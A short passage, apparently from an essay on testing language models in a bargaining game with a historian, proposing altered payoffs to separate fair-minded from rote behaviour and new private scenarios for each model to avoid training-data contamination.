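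Changing the payoffs would help with this last problem. If declining the plan gave the model 12 letters and the historian none, both a selfish and a fair-minded player should decline an offer of 8, even when chance set the division. A model that had only learned to sign whenever nobody was to blame would sign and get 4 fewer letters than if it had declined. The altered scenarios would also have to stay private, since they would stop working once models were trained on them.

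Private scenarios may not stay private for long, because testing a commercial model usually requires sending the text to the developer's servers, and researchers can't always be sure that it will stay out of future training data. The safest approach is to generate new scenarios for each new model and, if possible, to run the previous model on them too, so that any difference between the two models isn't due to a change in the questions.
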